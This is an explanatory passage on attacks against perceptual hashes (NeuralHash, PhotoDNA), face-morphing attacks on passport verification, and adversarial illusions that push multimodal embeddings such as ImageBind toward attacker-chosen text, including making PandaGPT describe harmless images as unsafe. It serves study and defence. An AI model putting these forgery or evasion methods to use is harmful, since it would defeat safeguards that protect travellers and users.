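No function can meet both demands for every picture. Suppose we fade a photo of a dog into a photo of a receipt over thousands of steps, each too small to notice. If every picture in the series must have the same hash as the one before it, the dog and the receipt end up with the same hash. A real perceptual hash therefore has to separate some pictures that look alike or match some that don't, and most do both. (Semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, have the same conflict with text.)

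### How NeuralHash produces 96 bits

NeuralHash is the perceptual hash that Apple introduced in 2021 to look for CSAM. As Bhatia and Meng describe it, a convolutional network trained with a contrastive objective turns the picture into an embedding of 128 numbers. The software then multiplies the embedding by a fixed random matrix with 96 rows. Each row defines a hyperplane, a flat boundary that cuts the embedding space in half. For each hyperplane, the picture gets a 1 if its embedding lies on the positive side and a 0 if it doesn't.

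For the photo app's two-number embeddings, a hyperplane is a line, and three lines give three bits. Suppose the bits record whether the first number is positive, whether the second is, and whether their sum is. The dog photo (3, 4) and its brightened copy (4, 3) both get 111, while the receipt (4, −3) gets 101. Equal bits count as a match, so the app pairs the dog with its copy and leaves out the receipt. But every other embedding with two positive numbers also gets 111, including (100, 1). Converting an embedding to bits discards its distance from each line, which adds new collisions to those the encoder already had.

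How often two pictures collide depends on the angle θ between their embeddings. A random hyperplane separates them with probability θ/180°, so the chance that all 96 bits agree is

(1 − θ/180°)^96.

If two embeddings are at right angles, the chance that all 96 bits of their hashes match is 1 in 2^96, the same as for an ideal 96-bit hash. At 30 degrees it is (5/6)^96, or about 1 in 40 million. NeuralHash can therefore come close to the ideal only if unrelated pictures have embeddings at wide angles to each other. Contrastive training encourages this for the pictures it compares, but doesn't guarantee it for every kind of photo people take.

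Sources disagree about whether Apple's system required all 96 bits to match. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, describes exact matching. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, the cryptographers Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel interpret Apple's documents as also allowing near matches. They counted only exact matches, and allowing near matches as well could add false matches but not remove any.

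### The birthday estimate

The number of pictures it takes to find a collision is much smaller than the number of possible hashes. Two random n-bit hashes agree with probability 1/2^n. A set of N pictures contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is about

N² / 2^(n+1).

The number of pairs among N items grows roughly with the square of N, which is why a room of only 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday. For an ideal n-bit hash, a collision becomes likely once N is around 2^(n/2). NeuralHash has 96 bits, so that is 2^48, or about 281 trillion pictures. Hardly any collection comes near that size, so if NeuralHash behaved like an ideal hash, comparing existing photos would be unlikely to turn up two unrelated pictures with the same hash.

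### Forged matches

Apple announced its plan to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with NeuralHash in August 2021. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar soon extracted NeuralHash from existing iPhone software and published a working copy. Another user then created two unrelated images with the same hash. Apple replied that it would use a different version to detect CSAM.

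Educated Guesswork's author was unsurprised, because the property that makes a perceptual hash useful also makes it easier to forge. Similar pictures get similar hashes, so an attacker can change a picture slightly, check whether its hash has moved closer to the target, and keep making changes that help. This doesn't work against a cryptographic hash because of the avalanche effect, in which even a small change to the input produces a very different hash. The author doubts that anyone could design a perceptual hash without this weakness, but isn't certain.

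Bhatia and Meng cite a 2021 white-box attack in which Struppek and colleagues tested forgery. The real list of hashes was secret, so they used the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures instead. They then altered 10,000 ImageNet pictures to try to give each one a hash on that list, and succeeded with 90.81% of them. The average structural similarity between the altered pictures and the originals was 0.96, on a measure that compares brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical pictures. A person would still see what the original showed, so these are perturbation-based examples.

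The software tried to match each picture to the nearest hash on the list, which is easier than matching an arbitrary one. If hashes were random, a picture's hash would differ from any given entry in about 48 of the 96 bits, but from the nearest of 20,580 entries in only about 29. The 90.81% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who has the whole list and doesn't care which entry the picture matches. An attacker who has only one hash and must match it has a harder task, and the experiment did not measure how often that would succeed.

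### Collisions between unmodified pictures

Forged pictures reveal little about how often the system would flag people whom nobody is attacking. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), by co-founder Brad Dwyer, reports a search for accidental collisions the day after news of the forged ones broke. Dwyer hashed all 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet and found 595 collisions, not counting exact duplicate files. Most were correct matches between copies that differed in size, watermark or cropping, but two were between unrelated pictures. A nail had the same 96-bit hash as a ski, and a hatchet had the same hash as a nematode, a kind of worm.

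Dwyer put the rate at 2 in 2 trillion pairs, but the 2 trillion counts each pair twice. The corrected rate is about one false collision per 500 billion pairs. Collisions were rare enough that Dwyer thought NeuralHash worked better than he had expected. They were still much more common than with an ideal 96-bit hash, which would have about a 1 in 10^17 chance of producing even one in ImageNet.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel studied faces, which are common both in phone libraries and in CSAM. They hashed 202,599 celebrity photos from the CelebA collection, several blurred versions of the same photos, and an equal number of pictures without people. They inspected the collisions and counted a pair as false only if the pictures were clearly different. The last column below gives the length of an ideal hash that would collide equally often.

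| Pictures | Pictures in false collisions | Pictures hashed before the first one | Equivalent ideal hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | – | – |
| Faces, not blurred | 24 | 2^16.1 (about 70,000) | 30.7 bits |
| Lightly blurred | 25 | 2^15.2 (about 38,000) | 30.6 bits |
| Only the face blurred | 12 | 2^16.1 (about 70,000) | 31.9 bits |
| Moderately blurred | 260 | 2^12.6 (about 6,200) | 27.2 bits |
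| Heavily blurred | 588 | 2^11.6 (about 3,100) | 26.0 bits |

NeuralHash produces about one false collision per 1.7 billion pairs of ordinary face photos, some 300 times its rate on ImageNet. By this measure, it performs like an ideal hash of about 31 bits on faces and 39 bits on ImageNet. The results for heavily blurred pictures are harder to interpret, because enough blur can make photos of different people look the same to a human too.

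Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel examined the individual bits of the hashes to find out why faces collide so often. In an ideal hash, each bit equals 1 for half of all pictures. If a bit equals 1 with probability p, two pictures agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.68 when p is 0.8. On pictures without people, every bit equaled 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range.

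Uneven bits account for only a small part of the problem. If the bits were uneven but independent of each other, the first collision among faces would take about 2^43.5 pictures, but it took 2^16.1. Most of the shortfall must come from bits that vary together. On faces, about 14% of bit pairs agreed noticeably more or less than half of the time, compared with 0.2% on pictures without people. We would expect this if the network places all frontal portraits in a narrow region of the embedding space. Many of the 96 hyperplanes would then have nearly all the faces on the same side, leaving few to distinguish one person from another.

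Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that theirs is the first work to demonstrate exact natural collisions in NeuralHash. That is wrong as worded, because Dwyer's two pairs are also exact and natural, and are nearly five years older. Bhatia and Meng credited those pairs in 2022, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel do not cite them. Their 2026 work did add a much higher rate for faces and an estimate of how the rate grows with the number of pictures. They found no false collisions in 202,599 pictures without people, which is consistent with Dwyer's search, since at the rate Dwyer found, a set of that size would contain one only about one time in 25.

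Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all of their results. However, the two researchers had no access to CSAM, and CelebA is a narrow collection of mostly frontal portraits, more than 70% of them of white people. More varied photos may collide less often.

### PhotoDNA

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and it is much more widely used than NeuralHash ever was. It produces a 1,152-bit hash using hand-written image-processing steps, without machine learning. Two pictures match if the distance between their hashes is below a threshold. Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold or the type of distance. Earlier research recommended a threshold between 150 and 175, measured as straight-line distance, and reported no false matches below 200.

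Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used leaked code to compare the unblurred CelebA faces. At a distance threshold of 150, they found one false match, a pair at distance 144, after about 2^17 (131,000) pictures. At a threshold of 175, they found 32, the first after about 2^14.6 (25,000) pictures. The 1,152-bit hash therefore resists false matches about as well as an ideal hash of 34 bits at the lower threshold and 29 bits at the higher one, although the 34-bit figure rests on a single pair of pictures.

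A PhotoDNA hash is twelve times as long as a NeuralHash hash, but at the higher threshold PhotoDNA matches different faces more often. A longer hash helps little if the extra bits mostly repeat information in the others, or if the matching rule tolerates many differences. As with SIFT, training can't explain these errors, because PhotoDNA's designers chose by hand which differences to ignore, including some that distinguish one face from another.

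In 2008, Microsoft, Farid and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) set a target of at most one misclassified image in 50 billion. A 2023 European Commission report repeats that figure as an estimate based on testing. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to Farid's 2019 testimony, which doesn't explain how it was derived. They estimate that in a set of 100 million faces, 16% of pictures would be involved in a false match at a threshold of 175, and 0.5% at a threshold of 150.

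These percentages are based on comparing every picture with every other. A real service compares uploads with a list, so the chance that an upload causes a false match depends on the length of the list and on how closely its pictures resemble the uploads. The 16% would apply to a portrait checked against a list of 100 million other portraits as uniform as those in CelebA, not to ordinary photos. The one-in-50-billion figure is given without the length of the list or the kind of pictures tested, so nobody can tell how many false matches to expect from it.

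### Apple's layers of checks

Apple planned to combine NeuralHash with other safeguards. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* describes a system in which a phone would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to each photo it uploaded to iCloud Photos, and Apple could read the match results only if an account passed a certain number of matches. In its published threat model, Apple (2021) assumes that NeuralHash will sometimes be wrong and explains which later step should catch each kind of error.

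Apple compared 100 million photos that were not CSAM with the hashes from NCMEC's collection and found 3 false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. For planning, it assumed a worse rate of one false match per million photos. Apple describes this margin as two orders of magnitude, although one in a million is only about 33 times the measured rate.

Open Privacy, a research group, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the 100 million photos showed, and that NeuralHash might perform differently on different kinds of picture. The later results on faces support that objection. The pornography test was also too small to give strong evidence. It found no matches among 500,000 pictures, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true false-match rate of up to 6 per million, which is higher than the worst case Apple assumed.

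The first layer, a threshold of 30 matches per account, reduces the risk from chance errors. Apple wanted the probability of wrongly flagging an account to be below one in a trillion. If each photo has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a library of 100,000 photos contains 0.1 false matches on average. The probability of 30 false matches stays below one in a trillion for libraries of up to roughly six million photos, so Apple's target is realistic under these assumptions.

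Photos in one library are not independent, though. Thirty shots of the same scene, taken a moment apart, are supposed to get the same or nearly the same hash, so if one matches by accident, the others may too. The assumed rate also depends on what the photos show. At the collision rate Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured for unblurred faces, a list of only about 1,700 similar portraits would produce one false match per million photos. Real lists and libraries are more varied than CelebA, which should make collisions rarer, but they are also probably much larger than 1,700 pictures.

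Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that the threshold gives no protection against forgery, because someone who can forge one matching picture can forge thirty and send them all to the same victim. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between noise and an adversary, and the threshold removes only the problem of noise.

Apple's next defense was to encrypt the list so that a forger would not know which hashes to aim for. According to Educated Guesswork, some hashes would probably get out anyway, because anyone who knows that a particular picture is on the list can compute its hash.

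Once an account had passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check a low-resolution version of each matching picture with a second perceptual hash. Apple says it chose this hash to reject pictures that someone had altered to fool NeuralHash. This works only if pictures that collide under NeuralHash are unlikely to collide under the second hash too. Two hashes can share collisions even if their outputs look different. The blog Educated Guesswork gives the example of a second hash that applies a cryptographic hash to NeuralHash's output. Its bits would bear no resemblance to NeuralHash's, but every pair that collides under NeuralHash would still collide. The blog's author guessed that Apple's second hash had a similar structure to NeuralHash but used different features, and asked Apple to publish statistics on how much the two overlap.

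The second hash also has to stay secret, since an attacker who had both hashes could search for a picture that matches under both. Keeping it secret is easier than protecting NeuralHash, which Apple had to install on every phone, because the second hash would run only on servers. Apple could also replace it without updating anyone's phone.

Human reviewers were the last layer and the only one that would judge what a picture shows. They would look at the low-resolution versions and report the account only if they saw CSAM. Their review would guard against chance errors and forgeries. It would also guard against someone putting the wrong picture on the list, which no hash can detect. For example, a government might pressure a child-safety organisation into adding a political image. To make this harder, Apple planned to use only hashes that at least two organisations in separate jurisdictions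 had submitted independently. Educated Guesswork argues that this offers little reassurance, since two governments could agree to add each other's images.

Human reviewers can check only so many matches. Roboflow raised the possibility of an attack that floods them with forged ones, and the second hash matters partly because it would reduce how many forgeries reach them.

### What became of the plan, and hash matching in 2026

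Apple postponed the system in September 2021 after widespread criticism and abandoned it in December 2022, saying in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that children can be protected "without companies combing through personal data". IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) summarises the fuller explanation given that year by Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety: scanning could create new openings for data thieves, lead to bulk surveillance, and prompt demands to search other encrypted messages. These objections would apply even if the hash were error-free.

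NeuralHash stayed on Apple's devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that a new version had appeared on Mac computers around the end of 2023. They could run it without knowing its inner workings. Like the earlier version, it produced 12 false collisions among the unblurred faces. Among heavily blurred faces it produced more than 1,000, up from 270 with the earlier version.

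Other companies still match hashes on their own servers, and British regulators want more of them to do so. In May 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, announced in *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* that it would recommend hash matching against intimate images shared without consent, including explicit deepfakes. It suggested using a shared database such as StopNCII and expected the change to take effect in autumn 2026, subject to Parliament. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers small businesses a hash-matching tool called *Image Intercept*.

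PhotoDNA is still widely used, and it may be vulnerable to deliberate collisions as well as accidental ones. In March 2026, VietnamPlus reported in *"Lỗ hổng" trong hệ thống phát hiện ảnh lạm dụng trẻ em* that researchers at KU Leuven, the Belgian university where Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel work, had reconstructed how PhotoDNA operates and shown that an attacker can make ordinary pictures match. If that is right, Microsoft can no longer easily rely on secrecy, and services that use PhotoDNA would need some of the later checks that Apple had planned.

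Meta reported a 2024 error rate of 0.12% after appeals. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider this consistent with their estimates, though an error rate after appeals and a collision rate among portraits may not measure the same thing. They think PhotoDNA may be manageable at the stricter threshold if a service provides extensive human review and a way to appeal. Even then, a wrongly flagged user can lose access to their account and its data while the appeal is pending.

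## Face recognition that accepts one photograph for two people

If two people blend their photographs into one, a face recognition system, such as one at a passport gate, may accept the result as a picture of either of them. Researchers call such a blend a morph. Getting a false match this way can take less work than getting one from NeuralHash, where an attacker has to search for a picture with the right hash. The two people don't need access to the face recognition system's encoder or to know which encoder it uses.

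### Face verification

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Ferrara and Franco (2022) describe its use at automated border gates, which compare a photo taken on the spot with the one stored in the traveller's electronic passport. An encoder turns both photos into embeddings, and the gate opens if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Some systems store the enrolled photo's embedding, called a template, instead of the photo.

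Engineers usually train such an encoder to name the person in each training photo, then remove the naming layer and keep the embedding. ArcFace, a widely used encoder whose embeddings have 512 numbers, adds a margin to this task, so the loss stays high unless each photo lies clearly closer to its own person than to anyone else. Most travellers were never in the training set, so the gate relies on whatever features separated the people who were.

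The threshold sets two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of one person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. Testers calculate both from ordinary photographs, so neither rate covers morphs.

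### How two people come to share a passport

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduces the problem with a story about a criminal who wants to take a flight but can't use his own passport because the police are looking for him, so he calls a friend. The paper made known an attack in which the friend applies for a passport with a photo that morphs their two faces together. The official sees that the photo resembles the applicant and issues a genuine passport, which the criminal can use at the border.

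The attack depends on applicants supplying their own photos, as many countries allow. Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, name Ireland and Estonia as countries where people could upload one digitally. Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Arc2Morph*, give two conditions for success. The morph must look enough like the applicant, and have few enough visible defects, to convince a human examiner, and the face recognition system must match it to both people. An examiner who knows neither person will find it hard to detect the morph when the two are of the same sex and similar in age and race.

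Slovenia's interior ministry has described real cases, which seem to have begun in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*. Several passengers on one flight were found to have passed through electronic gates with morphed passports. A Polish border guard had caught one of them. The travellers wanted to claim refugee status in Canada and had paid between €15,000 and €30,000. Nobody knows how common such passports are. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, note that the known cases were found through traditional border and immigration work, and that the rest are hard to count without technical means of detection.

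### The space between two people

Suppose u and v are the embeddings of two people, both scaled to length 1, and s is the cosine similarity between them. The point midway between them on the sphere is their normalised average:

m = (u + v) / ‖u + v‖.

Its similarity to each person is

cos(m, u) = cos(m, v) = √((1 + s) / 2).

Embeddings of unrelated people are roughly at right angles, so s is about 0 and the midpoint has a similarity of 0.71 to both. If the threshold is 0.4, the system accepts the midpoint as either person. It also accepts as either person every point on the arc from about 24 to 66 degrees from u, which is nearly half of the arc. The midpoint is even closer to both people if they look alike. When s is 0.3, for example, its similarity to each is 0.81.

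Kelly and colleagues call this midpoint the worst-case embedding because it maximizes the lower of its similarities to the two people. With a threshold of 0.4, the midpoint matches both people unless s is below −0.68, meaning that their embeddings point in largely opposite directions. The average of six embeddings at right angles to each other has a similarity of 0.41 to each, so in principle one point could also pass for six people.

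A threshold of 0.4 is nevertheless strict by the usual measure, which is how rarely two strangers match. If embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, two random ones would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, and a match at 0.4 would practically never happen by chance. Engineers can therefore choose a threshold at which two strangers almost never match each other, yet a large region of embeddings still matches both of them. To exclude the midpoint between two unrelated people's embeddings, they would need a threshold above 0.71, and the gate would then also reject genuine travellers whose scores had dropped below that because of ageing or bad lighting.

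Training does nothing to keep photos out of this shared region. ArcFace's margin keeps a gap between the people in the training set, but no training photo shows someone who is half one person and half another. As with the forged cheque, training doesn't penalize the encoder for placing such an input in the gap. But a blended photo won't necessarily land there. Fading one face gradually into another moves the embedding from u to v, but in 512 dimensions the path could pass far from both. Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*, describe the ideal midpoint as "in principle only a theoretical construct" until someone finds an image that produces it.

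### What real photographs do

The University of Bologna group that published the 2014 paper made the first measurements. Its page *Face Morphing* reports that recognition systems were very vulnerable to morphs, even under controlled conditions where they were otherwise accurate. Kelly and colleagues later compared morphs with the theoretical midpoint. For 506 pairs of similar-looking people, they counted how often three encoders accepted a morph as a match for both people. For each encoder, they set the threshold so that fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons between different people produced a match.

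| Encoder | The midpoint itself, without an image | Conventional blend of two photos | Image optimised against MobileFaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 63.0% | 43.1% |
| ArcFace | 100% | 85.4% | 61.1% |

The first column confirms that, for every pair and every encoder, there was a point that matched both people. The second shows that an ordinary blend usually has an encoding at such a point. MobileFaceNet is 99.55% accurate on a standard face verification test, yet it accepted nearly all of these morphs for both people.

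The third column shows results for images that Kelly and colleagues optimised using MobileFaceNet's weights. These images fooled MobileFaceNet every time, but against the other two encoders they did worse than conventional blends, which were not optimised against any encoder. An image tuned to one encoder exploits that encoder's peculiarities, whereas a blend contains features of both faces, which any encoder that has learned to recognise faces will respond to. Blends are therefore harder to defend against than forged hashes, because keeping the encoder secret or replacing it does little to hinder the attacker.

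More elaborate methods have not clearly outperformed the simple ones. Di Domenico and colleagues, who built a morphing system on a modern image generator, report that its morphs were about as effective as conventional blends, which had long been the hardest to withstand. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) still describes conventional blends as a strong, low-cost attack. Colbois and colleagues found a trade-off between looking realistic and passing for both people. When they attacked the same encoder they had used to make the images, over 90% of their blurrier morphs passed for both people, compared with 40% to 50% of the realistic ones.

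### NIST's evaluations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested recognisers and morph detectors since 2018, partly on morphs that developers have never seen. Its main measure of vulnerability is the mated morph presentation match rate, the fraction of morphs that match both of the people in them. As NIST's *FATE MORPH* page explains, it sets every recogniser's threshold at a false match rate of one in 10,000, then plots this fraction against the false non-match rate on ordinary photos. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, pick out these examples:

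| Recogniser | Morphs accepted for both people | Genuine pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A generic recogniser | 39% | 1.2% |
| cybercore-002 | 24% | under 1% |
| tinkoff-001 | 11% | 2.4% |
| visteam_001, designed to resist morphs | 4.8% | 11.2% |

NIST reported a general tendency for recognisers that rejected fewer genuine travellers to accept more morphs, although the generic recogniser did worse than cybercore-002 on both counts. A likely reason is that an accurate encoder can find a person's features despite a new hairstyle, ten years of ageing or poor lighting, so it can also find them in a picture that contains someone else's features. The recogniser designed to resist morphs rejected one in nine genuine pairs, far too many for an airport.

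Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* covers a 2026 talk by NIST's Mei Ngan. Over seven years, five leading developers had greatly reduced the rate at which their recognisers rejected genuine pairs, but had barely reduced their vulnerability to morphs, if at all. The most accurate recognisers were still highly susceptible.

This comparison depends on holding the false match rate fixed. A more accurate recogniser can also run at a stricter threshold, and so accept fewer morphs, without rejecting more travellers than its predecessor did. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) tested two algorithms on morphs made with a neural network. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, they accepted 1.99% and 2.96% of the morphs. At a stricter threshold, the second accepted 0.07% of the morphs and rejected 0.73%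 of genuine pairs. These rates are much lower than Kelly and colleagues', but the morphs, the pairs and the algorithms all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the threshold alone. Border agencies also tend to use improvements in accuracy to reject fewer travellers instead of tightening the threshold. Ngan and Grother write that busy gates with little fraud generally run at settings that keep false rejections low.

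A single match at one gate may be luck, and a traveller who shares a passport will want to use it more than once. The international standard ISO/IEC 20059, published in 2025, therefore recommends a measure called morphing attack potential. Di Domenico and colleagues describe it as a grid in which the entry in row 2 and column 3, for instance, is the percentage of morphs that match at least two photos of each person in at least three recognition systems. The percentages fall towards the bottom right, and the few morphs still counted there are the most dangerous.

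### Detecting a morph from a single photo

A passport office may have only the photo submitted with an application. Single-image detectors look for traces of editing, such as inconsistent skin texture or odd shapes around the iris and nostrils. Ngan, Grother and colleagues reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (2020) that these detectors generally missed over 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photos. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs in one set, which was made with a technique the university had developed.

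The best detectors have since become far more accurate. NIST said in August 2025 that they can detect up to 100% of morphs, again with 1% false alarms, if they have trained on examples from the software that made the morphs. On morphs from unfamiliar software, detection can still fall to well below 40%. The detectors use traces of editing as a proxy for the presence of two people, and an attacker can remove the traces while keeping both faces.

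Printing and scanning a photo can remove them too. In some countries, passport applicants submit a paper photo, which the passport authority scans. Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, printed and scanned 204 genuine photos and 5,483 morphs, then tested eight detectors trained only on digital images. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of morphs a detector misses equals the share of genuine photos it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%. The average rose from 11.00% on the digital images to 41.85% on the scans. One detector's rate rose from 5.10% to 77.51%, so reversing its answers would have made it more accurate.

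Scanning at a higher resolution made little difference, and a second scanner gave the same pattern. The scanned morphs remained highly effective against four face recognition systems. Printing changes the fine texture that the detectors use but preserves the facial features. Training on scanned images might recover some of the lost accuracy, but Paulo and colleagues deliberately didn't test this.

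### Comparing the photo with a live one

At a border gate, the system also has a live photo of the traveller. A differential detector examines both photos for evidence of a second person, so it depends less on how someone made the morph. A morph shares only part of its identity with the traveller, so its similarity score tends to fall between the scores typical of the same person and those typical of different people. Ngan and Grother recommend treating such a score as a possible sign of a morph, but warn that ageing, injury, surgery and poor image quality can lower a genuine traveller's score too.

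According to NIST's 2025 figures, the best differential detectors catch between 72% and 90% of morphs, across both public and undisclosed morphing methods. In a 2026 talk, Ngan gave the example of a leading detector that catches about 72% and wrongly flags one genuine traveller in 100. If one passport in 10,000 contained a morph, a million crossings would include 100 of them. The detector would catch 72 and stop about 10,000 innocent people, or roughly 140 for each morph caught. It is hard to lower the false alarm rate without missing more morphs. In 2022, a leading detector missed between 9% and 36% of morphs with false alarms at 1%, and all of them with false alarms at 0.1%. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background for now and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

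False alarms from the morph detector also affect the face recogniser used with it. Ngan and Grother write that an agency might make face recognition slightly less strict to keep queues moving, and accept that more impostors may get through. A lower threshold also enlarges the region of encodings that match both people, so the morphs the detector misses would pass more easily.

When someone renews a passport, the office can check for a morph by searching its database with the new photo. If the photo is a morph, the search may return two different people, or the right person with an unusually low score. Ngan and colleagues found in 2022 that this could work for renewals with few false alarms, but that it was not effective for new applicants, who have no earlier photo on file.

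Recognisers also have difficulty telling twins apart, and Ngan suggested that if developers concentrated on that problem, the weakness to morphs might disappear as well. An encoder that could distinguish twins would have to use small differences that present encoders ignore, which would allow a much stricter threshold. No measurements yet show that this works.

### Controlling how the photo is taken

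Ngan and Grother consider keeping morphs out of the system one of the most effective defences. In attended live enrolment, an official or a vetted photographer takes the picture and sends it directly to the issuing agency, so the applicant never has a file to alter. In 2022, Ngan and colleagues listed Norway and Sweden as countries that do this, with Germany due to follow in 2025. The main drawback is that applicants have to travel, which agencies can reduce by placing photographers in town halls and post offices.

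Photo booths and secure phone apps are cheaper but less trustworthy, because someone could hold up a tablet displaying a morph. They need their own software to detect such tricks. Passports that also store fingerprints or iris images offer another check, since agencies often collect these in person and morphing the photo doesn't alter them.

A gate still has to read passports from countries with weaker procedures. Ngan and Grother suggest that it could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to use live enrolment, which would reduce false alarms. It would also have to check the date of issue, because a passport issued before a country adopted live enrolment may remain valid for years.

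## Shared embeddings for images, sound and text

Some encoders place photographs, sentences and sounds in one embedding space. Software can then compare a picture with a caption or a recording with a picture, whereas a face recogniser compares photographs only with other photographs. An attacker can alter a picture so that its embedding is close to that of a sentence, without having any picture of what the sentence describes.

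### How different kinds of input come to share a space

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. It learned from pictures and captions collected on the web. Its contrastive objective pulls each picture's embedding towards its own caption's and pushes it away from other captions'. The encoders can then sort pictures into new categories without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The software writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a wolf", and chooses the category whose caption embedding is closest to the picture's.

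Meta's ImageBind adds sound, thermal images and other kinds of input to CLIP's embedding space. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, note that ImageBind was not trained on pairs of sounds and captions. Sounds and text are still comparable, because the sound of barking is encoded near pictures of dogs, which are already near the word "dog". They call this emergent alignment. AudioCLIP, a similar system, was trained on sounds with captions.

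Matching pairs in these spaces are not very close. Zhang and colleagues found that pictures and their correct labels had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 in ImageBind, compared with 0.09 for labels assigned at random. In AudioCLIP the figures were 0.14 and 0.07. The contrastive loss can be low even when these similarities are low, because it depends only on the gaps between them. With a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 0.2 gives the right caption e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times the weight of a wrong one. Moving a real pair from 0.29 to 0.9 therefore barely reduces the loss, and the range above 0.29 stays mostly empty.

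Programs that use these encoders work in two steps:

1. e = θ(x), where the encoder θ turns the input x into an embedding e;
2. y = φ(e), where the downstream task φ turns the embedding into a label, a picture or a text.

The second step, φ, receives only the embedding e, so developers can add a new kind of input without retraining φ. For example, PandaGPT, which writes text from ImageBind embeddings, accepts sounds even though it was trained only on pictures and text. But φ cannot check the embedding against the input.

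### Adversarial illusions

Zhang and colleagues, who presented their work at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, call an input an adversarial illusion if a person still sees or hears the original but its embedding lies close to a target of the attacker's choice. With white-box access, the attacker looks for a change δ to the picture x that minimises

1 − cos(θ_image(x + δ), θ_text(y)),

where y is the target text and no pixel may change by more than ε. The search is ordinary gradient descent, except that after each step the software pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. Sabour and colleagues had earlier matched one picture's embedding to another's, but here the target can be a sentence or a sound.

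Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target label. The table shows the pictures' average similarity to their target labels and how often zero-shot classification chose those labels.

| Picture and label | ImageBind similarity | Label chosen | AudioCLIP similarity | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
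| Unaltered, random label | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Changed by up to 1/255, random label | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Changed by up to 4/255, random label | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Changed by up to 16/255, random label | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

A change of 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, produced about twice the similarity of a real pair. The attack also worked on sounds and thermal images. At the limits usual in this field, it succeeded at least 99% of the time on every zero-shot task that Zhang and colleagues tried.

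A stricter similarity threshold would not help, because it would reject real pairs long before it rejected illusions. An attacker could also evade a system that flags scores as high as 0.96, which real pairs never approach, by stopping the search early. In a later experiment, illusions with an average similarity of only 0.26, slightly below that of real pairs, still fooled ImageBind's zero-shot classification 98% of the time.

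### Tasks the attacker doesn't know about

The attacker's objective contains the encoder θ but not the task φ. If the illusion's embedding is nearly the same as the target's, any task that treats similar embeddings alike will produce the output it would for the target. Zhang and colleagues' example is an app that describes pictures aloud. The app takes no text as input, but an attacker can use a sentence as the target because the image encoder places pictures in the same space as sentences. Planners that compare a predicted embedding with a goal's embedding are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

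Tests on two generators that the attack did not use confirmed this. BindDiffusion generates a picture from an ImageBind embedding. When it was given the embeddings of illusions, a separate classifier assigned the attacker's label to 64% of the generated pictures and the original label to none. When it was given the embeddings of unaltered pictures, only 42% of the generated pictures got the right label, so the generator reproduced the attacker's target more reliably than real content. Another test altered harmless thermal-camera pictures to match the target "A criminal with a gun". GPT-4o judged 68% of PandaGPT's descriptions of the altered pictures to be unsafe (the paper's prose gives 64%), and none of its descriptions of the originals.

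Some tasks are harder to attack than others. Illusions with a similarity of 0.26 to the target almost always changed the zero-shot label, but the classifier never ranked the attacker's label first for pictures generated from them. When Zhang and colleagues continued the search until the similarity reached 0.37, the classifier ranked that label first for 38% of the pictures. An attacker who doesn't know the task therefore has a reason to get as close to the target as possible.

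### Attacks without the encoder's weights

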